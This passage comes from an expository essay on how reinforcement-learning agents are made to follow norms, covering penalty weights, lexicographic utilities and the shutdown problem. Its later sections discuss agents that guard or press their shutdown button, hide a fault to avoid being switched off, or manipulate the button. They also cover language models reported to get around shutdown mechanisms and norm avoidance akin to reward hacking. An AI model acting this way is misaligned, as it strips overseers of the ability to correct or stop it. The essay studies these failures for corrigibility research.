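The penalty for missing the sunset came to 15.5 and the penalty for entering a dangerous area to 57.5. The more important norm therefore has little more than a quarter of the weight of the less important one. A simplified version of the problem, with invented earnings and no discounting, shows how this can happen:

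| Policy | Earnings | Dangerous areas entered | At market by sunset? | Score with penalties of 17 (sunset) and 56 (danger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | No | −17 |
| Short route | 40 | 1 | Yes | −16 |
| Long route | 95 | 2 | Yes | −17 |

The priority order puts the short route first because it reaches the market in time with as little danger as possible. The long route earns 55 more but enters one more dangerous area, so the danger penalty has to exceed 55. With a danger penalty of 56, the short route scores 40 − 56 = −16. Staying at home must score less than that, so the sunset penalty has to exceed 16. The sunset penalty can be lower than the danger penalty because the merchant already has to go to the market to earn anything.

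The penalties therefore measure how much extra pressure the merchant needs to obey. If a customer at the market pays a bonus of 20 for any delivery, the short route scores 4 even after the danger penalty. That is higher than the score for staying at home, even with no sunset penalty, although the sunset norm is as important as before. If the goods become worthless, the short route scores −56 and staying at home scores −17, so the merchant stays at home and breaks its most important norm. The penalties preserve the norms' order of priority only for the earnings the program used to set them.

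(The designer could make the sizes look right. A sunset penalty of 100 would also work in the table, since it only makes staying at home worse. The small number comes from asking for the lowest total.)

Kasenberg and Scheutz do want their weights to express importance. They suggest using a priority order to decide between norms, and using weights only when norms have equal priority or the order cannot compare them. Their example of a cleaning robot, however, uses only weights: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for protecting people from injury. The robot adds up its weighted violations, and because it has no earnings to set against them, its weights come much closer to measuring importance than the merchant's do.

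In one scenario, the robot finds broken glass and cannot warn the person in the next room. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, because there is a one in eight chance that the person walks in. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the telephone and has an 80 per cent chance of still being on it when the robot arrives. The discount factor is 0.99, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for never having a clean floor again is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is 103.96, which is less than 200, so the robot gives its warning and leaves the glass there for ever. If the discount factor were 0.999 and each norm were just as important as before, the penalty for a permanently dirty floor would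 be 1,000 and the robot would vacuum up the glass.

### Norms that nobody has ranked

Neufeld and colleagues require a total order, in which every norm ranks above or below every other. They mention that the method could extend to some partial orders. A total order is easy to supply for the trader that must choose between injury and litter, but not everyone would agree on whether a delivery robot should break a promise rather than invade someone's privacy.

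The order of the norms is harmless if they never conflict. Neufeld and colleagues prove that if in every state some action is best for all the norms at once, then there is a policy that minimises the violations of every norm, so the norms don't need to be ranked. If two norms do conflict, the order decides which takes priority, and the designer has to choose an order even without a view on which norm matters more.

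She could instead run the program with every order that fits the rankings she does accept, and see which policies rank highest. The convex hull is the same for every order, so the program would have to compute it only once, before training. But ten unranked norms have 3,628,800 orders, and even for the merchant's two conflicting norms on a small grid, computing the hull took about two and a half hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies on the hull can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton.

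Keeping a separate value for each norm makes the rules easier to change. In a further test, the merchant may not take wood from trees, and the program sets the penalty at 88.1. After 15 steps, a new permission allows the merchant to take wood when it is carrying none. The permission works as a reward of 88.1, which cancels the penalty. The merchant leaves the first tree alone, takes wood from the second and then obeys the prohibition again. The designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. She may then have to solve for the other penalties again, but she does not have to recompute the hull.

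A designer can sometimes write the norms so that they do not conflict. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes a self-driving car that must move to the right for an emergency vehicle but must not do so if a cyclist is there. The first norm has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2. The car knows that an emergency vehicle is coming but cannot tell whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving breaks a norm of weight 2 and staying breaks one of weight 1, so the car stays. If it compared the average weight of broken norms instead, it would move whenever it thought the chance of a cyclist was below one half. Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

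They then rewrite the norms in terms of what the car believes. It must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it has not ruled out a cyclist. The two conditions cannot both hold, so the norms do not need to be ordered and their weights do not matter. Whoever drafted the norms still had to decide between the emergency vehicle and the cyclist, and could do so only because she foresaw the conflict.

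### Paying an agent to comply

In an earlier paper, *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that it matters whether an agent loses points for breaking a norm or gains them for keeping it. The original restraining bolt, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues designed and named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, rewards an agent for satisfying a formula. This causes a problem for conditional norms. An agent that must not take wood when it is at a tree also satisfies the norm whenever it is not at a tree, so it collects the reward at every step at which it does not break the norm.

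Neufeld and colleagues work through a small example with one dangerous area, a rock and a tree. The merchant gets 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it unloads at the market. It also gets a reward r at every step at which it is not taking wood. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting in the dangerous area, the merchant might follow any of three policies:

- *Obey*: fight its way out, take only the ore and go to the market;
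- *Take wood*: do the same but take the wood as well, which forfeits r at one step;
- *Stay*: keep trying to escape from the bandits, without success, until it has taken as much damage as it can after 15 attempts and loses 50 points.

The wood is worth 50 points at the tree and another 100 at the market six steps later, so r must exceed 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.1 for obeying to beat taking the wood. But staying lasts five steps longer than going to the market, and each of these steps also brings in r, so r must be less than about 60.0 for obeying to beat staying. No reward can meet both conditions. In experiments with rewards of this kind, the merchant got stuck in cycles.

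A penalty for taking the wood also has to exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit. The values of the three policies from the start are:

| Scheme | Obey | Take wood | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 59 per compliant step | 459.6 | 488.6 | 458.2 |
| Reward of 104 per compliant step | 752.7 | 752.2 | 815.6 |
| Penalty of 104 per violation | 75.4 | 74.8 | −10.3 |

Rewarding compliance is equivalent to penalizing violations and adding a fixed reward at every step. If all runs had the same length, the fixed reward would add the same amount to each policy's total, and the two schemes would rank policies identically. But the merchant can choose how long its run lasts, so the fixed reward gives it an incentive to prolong the run.

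### Loops in behaviour and loops in preference

In a well-known 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but gave no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. If the agent earned one point for each metre of progress, a circle that took it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back would earn 10 points, and it could repeat the circle indefinitely.

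Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed this case in 1999 in their work on shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that help an agent learn without changing what it ought to do. Without discounting, their condition is that the shaping rewards must sum to zero around every loop that brings the agent back to the same state. The designer can guarantee this by giving each state a fixed number, its potential, and paying the agent the difference whenever it moves:

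shaping reward = potential of the new state − potential of the old state

If the potential is minus the distance from the goal, the bicycle gains 10 points on the way toward the goal and loses 10 on the way back. If the rewards around some loop do not sum to zero, they change the best policy in some environments.

A reward for compliance fails this test, because a harmless loop of eight steps earns 8r and the agent can repeat it. Penalties for violations add nothing to a harmless loop. They make a loop that contains a violation worse, but in that case they are meant to change the best policy. Penalties do not prevent every kind of circling, though. The merchant that had only the norm against danger circled near its home because it could not go anywhere else without entering a dangerous area. It earned no reward for circling, but the penalty outweighed what it would gain by going to the market.

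The agent riding the bicycle in circles has transitive preferences. Its total is 10 after one circle, 20 after two and 30 after three, and it prefers three circles to two and two to one. Its loop in behaviour is easy to confuse with a preference cycle because both bring an agent back to where it started. But the bicycle agent returns with more of what it is maximising, whereas the stamp collector in the money pump returns to the same stamp with less money.

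Differences in a fixed score always sum to zero around either kind of loop, so no fixed score for stamps can produce the collector's preferences, and no fixed score for places can produce the bicycle's 10 points per circle. But the bicycle agent chooses between whole rides rather than places, and each ride has one total.

### Contrary-to-duty obligations

Norms often cover what to do after someone has broken another norm. A driver should not hit anyone, but if she does, she should stop and help. Philosophers call the second norm a contrary-to-duty obligation, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations are difficult to represent in formal logic. Neufeld and colleagues found that joining the two norms into a single formula of temporal logic makes the second redundant, because an agent that satisfies the formula never breaks the first. The formula therefore gives no guidance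 to an agent that cannot avoid breaking the first norm.

Adding up penalties handles this well. Suppose that the merchant should avoid dangerous areas and that, if bandits attack it in one, it should hand over its goods instead of fighting. Let the penalties be a for entering and b for fighting:

| Conduct | Violations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of danger | None | 0 |
| Enters and hands over its goods | First norm | −a |
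| Enters and fights | Both norms | −(a + b) |

Engesser and Ciabattoni observe that violating both norms gives a larger total penalty than violating only the first, whatever positive penalties one chooses. This is because each row dominates the next, so there are no incomparable outcomes for the sum to rank.

The penalties still have to be large enough to outweigh the merchant's interest in its goods. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues found by trial and error that penalties of 5 and 120 were large enough. The 2025 program put the minimum at 2.9 and 67.7. With either pair, the merchant handed over its goods when the simulation forced it through the first dangerous area, then avoided the second. Without the resetting automata, the merchant would have been penalized for its first visit to a dangerous area and then had no reason to avoid another.

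The penalty for fighting is again much larger than the penalty for entering, though entering is the primary offence, because a merchant loses a lot by handing over its goods. The sum of the penalties is a reliable way to compare two outcomes only when one breaks every norm at least as often as the other. If we ignore discounting, a merchant that enters 24 dangerous areas and hands over its goods each time loses 24 × 2.9 = 69.6 points in penalties, while one that enters a single area and fights loses 70.6. The first breaks one norm 24 times and the second breaks each norm once, so neither dominates and the weights determine the ranking. Engesser and Ciabattoni accept that someone has to choose appropriate weights when several norms interact.

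An earlier system did worse because it gave the same penalty for any violation. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a theorem prover to check each action against a set of rules, and penalised the agent if the action was provably forbidden. One of the two limits reported in the paper concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is broken. Suppose a trader must deliver today, must send a refund if it doesn't, and can take only one action. The duty to deliver rules out every other action, so sending the refund and doing nothing are both forbidden. Both get the same penalty, so the trader has no reason to send the refund rather than do nothing. Separate penalties for the two norms remove this problem.

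The other limit is that when one norm overrides another, the agent isn't penalised for breaking the weaker one, because the prover treats obedience to the stronger norm as full compliance. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. It is less satisfactory if the agent brought the conflict on itself, say by promising the same goods to two customers, because without a penalty it has no reason to avoid such conflicts. The merchant of 2025 is penalised for the dangerous area it has to cross, which gives it a reason to avoid conflicts where it can. But the sum penalises conflicts whether or not they are the agent's fault, so it would penalise the parent as well.

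Agents can also escape a norm by changing the circumstances in which it applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend. The merchant with permission to take wood while carrying none could take some, drop it and take more. Whether this increases its score depends on the points for gathering wood and the penalty for unloading it in the wrong place. The priority order does not prevent this, because the merchant has not violated any norm.

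### Do people treat norms as rewards?

The merchant obeys norms because violations lower its total. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (2018), Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman proposed that reinforcement learning can also describe why people comply. They wanted to describe rival explanations in the same terms so that researchers could ask which part of a decision a norm changes. For example, someone who hands in a lost wallet may expect blame if she keeps it, or may find keeping it unpleasant in itself. In the first case, the norm changes what she expects to happen if she keeps the wallet, and in the second, it changes how rewarding keeping it is.

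*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) instead models a person as if she had a large language model in her brain and acted by completing patterns. She in effect answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" On this view she hands in the wallet because that is how the pattern continues. Norms come from shared habits of approval and disapproval, and disapproval may be as slight as a frown.

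*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes the case against reward more directly. It lists five features of human norms that a theory should explain: norms depend on context, are largely arbitrary in content, mostly work automatically, can change quickly, and rely on social sanctions. The paper accepts that incentives affect people, but claims that pattern completion can explain everything that reward can, and more simply, because it needs no basic scalar reward. It adds that theories of reward have to take people's tastes as given, whereas its own theory lets tastes develop from experience and culture.

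Parsimony and the origin of tastes concern how best to explain behaviour. They could be good reasons even if everyone's preferences were complete and transitive, so they are separate from the objection that some outcomes are incomparable or that some preferences form cycles. One of Leibo and colleagues' complaints does apply to the merchant. They point out that a modeller who uses rewards has to reduce much of social life to a few numbers, with little to guide the choice, and that small changes in the order of those numbers can change the results dramatically. The same is true of penalties of 10 and 1 for injury and litter.

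The argument from parsimony is harder to accept. A scalar reward is one number per step, while a language model contains a vast amount of information about its culture. The theory has no reward function to specify, but it assumes a person who already knows what people like her do. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that they start there and have less to say about how she absorbed her culture. Whether this is simpler than a theory with rewards depends on whether one counts what the model has learned as part of the theory. And if pattern completion can reproduce any behaviour that people have ever recorded, explaining the same data as reward is not much of an achievement.

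Doing without reward appeals to a designer because she can state norms in words. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray mobile phone for its owner. Researchers used to worry about how to write a reward function for this, but a robot that runs on a language model can be told to behave as a human cleaner would. The automated trader could be given its instructions about injury and litter in the same way, without penalties. When the two norms conflict, it would still have to choose, but without a fixed score to determine its choice. It might choose Q over P when the question is about safety and P over Q when the question is about tidiness. With penalties of 10 and 1, the trader made the wrong choice, but it made the same choice every time and could never have had a preference cycle.

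## An instruction to shut down that outranks every task

The designer of the automated trader will want to be able to switch it off, whatever it is doing. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews experiments in which some language models got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and a follow-up in which clearer instructions stopped this.

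### Why a finite penalty fails

Suppose the trader earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 50 if it ignores an instruction to shut down. With three deliveries left, carrying on scores 30 − 50 = −20 and shutting down scores 0, so the trader shuts down. With six deliveries left, carrying on scores 60 − 50 = 10, so it ignores the instruction. As with litter and injury, a larger penalty only raises the number of deliveries at which this happens. Rewarding the trader for being off can make it shut down without being told to. If being off earns 50 points and only three deliveries are left, the trader will press its own shutdown button, because the deliveries would earn only 30.

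Thornley proves a more general result. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, guard it or press it, and each choice gives a different chance of ending up off, say 50, 10 and 90 per cent. Suppose the trader expects 100 points if it stays on and 20 if it goes off. Leaving the button alone is worth 60 points on average, guarding it 92 and pressing it 28, so the trader guards it. If it expected 20 points from staying on and 100 from going off, it would press it. The trader has no reason to interfere only if it expects exactly the same from both, and an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will seldom do so.

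The theorem assumes that the agent cares about where its actions lead and does not object to tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad doubts that this describes an agent that someone has just asked to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes will object to disobeying, and the request is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the request makes the trader think there is a 10 per cent chance that carrying on ends in a disaster worth −1,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is less than the 20 for shutting down, so the trader shuts down willingly.

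This is a good reason to expect less resistance than the theorem suggests, but the decision still depends on the trader's own estimate. If the trader puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, carrying on is worth 89, so the trader carries on. People need the button most when the agent's estimates are wrong. Some designers have therefore looked for a rule under which no estimate of the task's value can outweigh the instruction.

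### Lexicographic utility

A lexicographic utility gives each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. To compare two outcomes, the agent looks at the first entry in each list, and the higher one wins. If the first entries are equal, it looks at the second entries, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words. Formally, a list u ranks above a list v if there is some place k such that

u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ

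For the trader, let the first entry be 1 if it ends up on or off as instructed and 0 if it does not, and let the second entry be its points. After an instruction to shut down, it might have these options, with the best first:

| Conduct | Utility |
|---|---|
| Shuts down after locking up the goods | (1, 5) |
| Shuts down and leaves the goods in the street | (1, 0) |
| Carries on trading | (0, 1,000,000) |

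The trader won't disobey even for a million points, but if one way of obeying earns five points and another earns none, it prefers the first. An infinite bonus for obedience would remove that preference, because ∞ + 5 is no greater than ∞ + 0.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent averages each entry separately. A 99 per cent chance of (1, 5) with a 1 per cent chance of (0, 0) averages to (0.99, 4.95), which ranks below a certain (1, 0). The gamble ranks below (1, 0) at any chance of (1, 5) short of 100 per cent, and above it at 100. No probability makes the two equally good, so the agent violates continuity, the fourth of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

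### Debreu's proof

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no single score, however complicated, can reproduce the lexicographic order of all pairs of real numbers.

1. For every real number x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Pick a fraction q(x) that lies between them.
2. If x is less than z, then (x, 1) ranks below (z, 0). It follows that q(x) < u(x, 1) < u(z, 0) < q(z).
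3. Every real number therefore has a fraction of its own. But one can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Georg Cantor showed that one cannot do this with the real numbers. So u does not exist.

Debreu's proof applies only when the first entry can take uncountably many values, and the trader's takes only two. If nothing is uncertain, a single number can reproduce the trader's preferences. One such score adds t/(1 + t) to the first entry, where t is the number of points. The three options in the table then score about 1.83, exactly 1 and just under 1. But this score misranks some gambles. A guaranteed point adds 0.5, while an even chance of 9 points or none adds only 0.45 on average, although it brings in an average of 4.5 points. When outcomes are uncertain, the first entry is the probability of obeying, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Debreu's proof then works with probabilities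 in place of x, so no score can reproduce the trader's ranking of all gambles.

### Hausner's theorem

Also in 1954, Melvin Hausner showed what preferences look like without continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his theorem: preferences among lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by a list of utilities, where the agent averages each utility over the possible outcomes and compares the averages lexicographically. If continuity also holds, one utility is enough, and the theorem becomes von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

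Preferences determine the list less precisely than they determine an ordinary utility. We can change the zero and unit of each entry, and also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. If we added 100 times the trader's first entry to the points in its second, its preferences would stay the same, because the second entry matters only when two options have equal first entries.

### When a large weight is enough

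With a finite set of options, a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order exactly. Suppose that the trader's policies obey the instruction with probability 0, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, and earn between 0 and 100 points. The smallest difference in obedience is 0.1, so any weight above 1,000 on obedience makes that difference worth more than 100 points. In general, the condition is

weight > largest difference in points / smallest non-zero difference in obedience

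With more criteria, one sets the weights in order, starting with the lowest-ranked criterion and working up. Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster published results of this kind in 1983. The injury penalty for a trader that could drop at most twelve pieces of litter was based on the same reasoning.

The weight needed depends on which other policies are available. If someone adds a policy that obeys with probability 0.999, the weight has to exceed 100,000. If earnings have no upper limit, or differences in the probability of obeying can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough. Debreu's result therefore matters to a designer who wants one rule for situations she cannot list in advance. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a known and fixed environment.

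### Lexicographic decision processes

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition, called Safety First, under which it needs two. The condition is that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. If the agent also prefers some safe outcomes to others, and its preferences among safe options are continuous, no scalar reward can represent its goal.

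The bad outcome then has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, v), where v is its ordinary value. A gamble that is safe with probability α, with average value v when safe, has utility (α − 1, αv). An option that is 90 per cent safe and worth 10 if safe has utility (−0.1, 9). One that is 95 per cent safe and worth 2 if safe has utility (−0.05, 1.9), and it ranks higher because its first number is larger.

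To extend this to a series of steps, they assume that past events do not change the agent's ranking of possible futures, unless an event ends the run and nothing afterwards matters. Let s be minus the probability of a later disaster and v the second entry. For a safe step that doesn't end the run, the two entries are

s(step, then future) = s(future)

v(step, then future) = (1 + s(future)) × r(step) + γ(step) × v(future)

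where r is the reward for the step and γ is a positive multiplier, like a discount factor. Suppose that a step earns 5, and that the future holds a 10 per cent chance of disaster and is otherwise worth 10. Then s is −0.1 and v is 9. With γ = 1, the whole run has a second entry of 0.9 × 5 + 9 = 13.5, which is 90 per cent of 15. A disaster thus wipes out whatever the agent earned before it.

(Their more general theorem, without Safety First, promises a finite list. That needs a further assumption if runs can have any length. Imagine an agent for which any extra chance of a longer run outweighs everything about shorter ones. It satisfies all the axioms, but each length needs its own entry.)

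Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite world, an agent with such preferences has a policy that always takes the same action in the same state and is optimal from every starting point. To find it, one keeps only the actions that are best for the first entry, then chooses among them by the second. Each stage is an ordinary problem with a scalar reward.

With a constraint, the best choice in one situation can depend on how often other situations arise. Suppose a courier must keep its average risk of an accident to 5 per cent a day. From the north depot, a fast road earns 10 with a 10 per cent risk, and a slow road earns 4 with no risk. A courier that always starts there does best to toss a coin between the roads. But if it starts half its days at a south depot, where the only road is safe, it can take the fast road every day it starts in the north. If avoiding accidents came first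 in a lexicographic utility, the courier would always take the slow road from the north. Lexicographic goals violate only continuity, but constrained goals also violate independence, as in the earlier example of the animal with a limit on its safety balance.

The theorem assumes that every entry shrinks from one step to the next, as discounted rewards do. The probability of disaster in the equation above does not shrink, so the theorem as stated does not cover the case that Safety First describes. Extending the theorem to cover this case is probably easy, because a finite world always has a fixed policy that minimises the chance of ever reaching a given state.

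### Putting the instruction first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the shutdown instruction the first entry. ("Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others.) In the paper, the robot must never block a shutdown when told to turn off, or cause one when told to stay on. Its preferences between tasks and its preferences about being on or off must also not affect each other.

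This last requirement makes the utility a sum of two parts, one for being on or off and one for the task. The other two requirements can then hold for every task only if the first part changes with the instruction, so that being off is worth more after "shut down" and less after "stay on". A robot could easily fail to learn this from people's choices. If the data do not record the instructions, it learns to prefer whichever state people chose more often, and will then block or cause shutdowns accordingly. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build in the part that depends on the instruction and let the robot learn only the part about the task.

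They first try a fixed bonus for following the instruction, which works if it exceeds the largest difference a task can make to the score. These differences add up across tasks, and the number of tasks can be arbitrarily large, so they replace the bonus with a separate first entry. This does not quite establish their title's claim that safety requires such utilities, because discounting can limit the total, as it did for litter. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of deliveries at 10 points each is worth only 100, so a bonus of 101 is enough.

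Their solution assumes that people sometimes misjudge tasks but never the shutdown instruction, and that the surroundings can cope when the machine stops, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They think the instruction can be given strict priority because its meaning is clear, whereas "do not kill" might forbid a robot from driving at all, since every journey carries some risk.

A more serious limitation is that the instruction is already fixed when the robot chooses. Suppose the trader has a fault, and its designer will shut it down if she finds out. If she finds out, it obeys and ends with (1, 20). If it hides the fault, she gives no such instruction, and it ends with (1, 100). The first entries are equal, so the trader compares the points and hides the fault. Giving obedience strict priority therefore does not stop an agent from preventing the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues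 acknowledge the related gap that their model leaves out time, so an agent might accept a loss now in order to be able to manipulate the button later.

### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts more than obedience ahead of the task. ("Corrigible" agents are those that let people correct them or shut them down.) The agent has five scores, in descending order of importance:

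1. waiting for a person's approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding actions that change what it could still achieve;
5. doing the task.

The third score would stop the trader from lying about its fault. But it only checks statements the agent makes, so the trader could still say nothing.

Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. It works because the task score always lies between −B and B. Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights, which decrease down the list, and c for the smallest impact that counts as a violation of the fourth score. The conditions are

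α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

With B = 10, c = 0.5 and a weight of 1 on the task, α₄ must exceed 40. Weights of 74, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet all the conditions. If c is 0.001, α₄ must exceed 20,000. The required weight depends on the smallest difference, as it does in the example of the trader's obedience.

The agent gets +1 on the first score for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. With these weights, the best policy is to always wait, so the trader would have to ask before every delivery and would be competent only while somebody was there to answer.

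Nayebi also states that no single scalar reward can make an agent fully corrigible. The proof assumes that being off gives no reward for ever, that disasters give some reward, and that the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that maximises such a reward will avoid being off, but that is because of how much reward each outcome gives. Nayebi's own agent also has a scalar reward, since it adds its five scores into one number at each step and maximises the discounted sum. This reward can, however, depend on the agent's history and beliefs.

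The guarantee for a single step also covers agents that have learned their scores imperfectly, since the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error. The guarantee for several steps is much weaker than it looks, because it requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. The margin for the fourth score is always less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are each larger than α₄, so the condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, which is too short-sighted for most tasks that take several steps.

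### Strict priority leaves no gaps

A lexicographic order is complete. If two lists agree in every entry, the outcomes are equally good. Otherwise, the first entry where they differ determines which is better. Dominance leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1,000,000) unranked, because the first is better on obedience and the second on points. The lexicographic order puts obedience before points, so it ranks (1, 0) higher. It therefore removes the incomparability instead of preserving the partial order.

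The designer wants a shutdown instruction to take strict priority over every task. But if nobody has ranked injury against litter, giving either one strict priority adds a judgement that nobody made, just as choosing a pair of weights would. Putting avoiding injury first favours the policy that litters twelve times, while putting avoiding litter first favours the one that injures someone. Keeping only the rankings on which both orders agree leaves only dominance.

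Benavoli and colleagues note that the two approaches can be combined. For example, obedience could come first and a partial order of tasks second. The taxi would then always stop when told to, and its two good routes would remain incomparable.

### Thornley's gap between long and short runs

Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Thornley (2025) calls the method constructive decision theory, which means using simple formal conditions from decision theory to design and train agents. The condition here is that the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, it prefers a short run with 2 coins to a short run with 1, but has no preference between either of these and a long run with 5.

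The agent prefers 2 coins to 1 in a short run, so by the small-improvement argument this must be a gap and not a tie. Its preferences therefore violate completeness, whereas strict priority violates only continuity.

Such an agent compares plans one length at a time. If it spends a coin on guarding its button, it has a coin less in a short run and a coin less in a long one, so it has no reason to do so. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on this idea in 2026. The agents collected coins on a grid and could make a run longer by moving onto a button. Cullen and colleagues gave them two marks:

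neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

usefulness = Σ P(length) × (coins collected on average / most coins possible), with both coin figures taken at that length

When there are two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if they are equally likely and about 0.47 if one has a 90 per cent chance. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on the second mark, usefulness, and still collect far fewer coins than it could. Suppose that a short run offers at most 1 coin and a long one at most 9. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 9. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and gets 5 on average, yet its usefulness is perfect. Raising the 9 can make the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins an agent can expect. The objection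 is strong wherever an agent has good reasons to keep going, because the same preference for a longer run could lead it to guard its shutdown button or to recharge its battery.

The gap may also fail to keep the agent from interfering with the button. *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* answers the charge that such gaps lead to sure losses, but *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises the separate worry that an agent might manipulate the button to get better outcomes of one length, without changing the overall odds of each length. Suppose the trader earns 10 points for a long day in dry weather, 2 for a long day in rain and 1 for a short day in either, and half of all days are dry. If the trader leaves its button alone, someone presses the button early on half the days, whatever the weather, and long days earn 6 on average. If the trader stops anyone from pressing the button on dry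 days and presses it itself on wet ones, half its days are still long, but each long day now earns 10.

The trader gains from the manipulation only if it chooses its plan before seeing the weather. If it instead decides each morning, guarding the button improves neither a long dry day nor a short one. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on when the agent chooses as well as what it prefers.

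## Strict and softened priority between norms in Pac-Man

Strict priority is workable for an instruction to shut down, because a machine can usually be certain of obeying it. Most norms leave some risk of violation whatever the agent does. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car can drive its owner to her destination, or ignore her and stay in the garage. Every trip risks a collision and staying in the garage doesn't, so with strict priorities the car never leaves.

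Suppose that the chance of a collision on a trip is one in a million. If the first entry is the probability of avoiding a collision and the second is the value of the trip, the car compares

driving = (0.999999, v) and staying = (1, 0)

Driving ranks lower whether v is 10 or ten billion. It still ranks lower if better brakes cut the risk to one in a billion, because 0.999999999 is less than 1. The value of the trip matters only if the two risks are exactly equal, which estimated risks rarely are. Alcaraz points out that an agent still learning may value two equally good actions at 0.999 and 0.998, and strict priority then needlessly discards one.

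*Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) describes a Pac-Man agent of Neufeld's that gave strict priority to the norm against eating ghosts. When the agent had to estimate the values of its moves from a few features of the game, it stayed where it started, because any move carried some risk of breaking the norm.

### The maze and its norms

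Neufeld and colleagues also used Pac-Man, in a maze of 5 by 18 squares. Pac-Man gets 10 points for each of 55 food pellets and 500 for eating them all, and loses a point at every step. Two ghosts wander at random, and Pac-Man loses the game and 500 points if it runs into one. But each of the maze's two power pellets scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795, which requires eating both ghosts twice. Without eating any ghosts, Pac-Man can score at most 995.

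The experiments combine four norms in various ways:

- *Vegan*: do not eat ghosts.
- *Permission*: Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost. Together with the vegan norm, this makes a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which must leave only the orange ghost alone.
- *Hungry*: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- *Penalty*: after eating a ghost, stand still for one turn. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Pac-Man cannot both meet the hungry deadline and remain vegan. It can meet the deadline and remain vegetarian by eating the blue ghost, but the orange one may be easier to catch.

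As in the merchant study, the agent loses points for each violation, and small automata track the norms. The game has far too many states for a table of values, so Neufeld and colleagues used two algorithms based on neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each move and picks the move with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the moves directly, in small steps, making moves that turned out better than expected more likely.

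### The search for penalties

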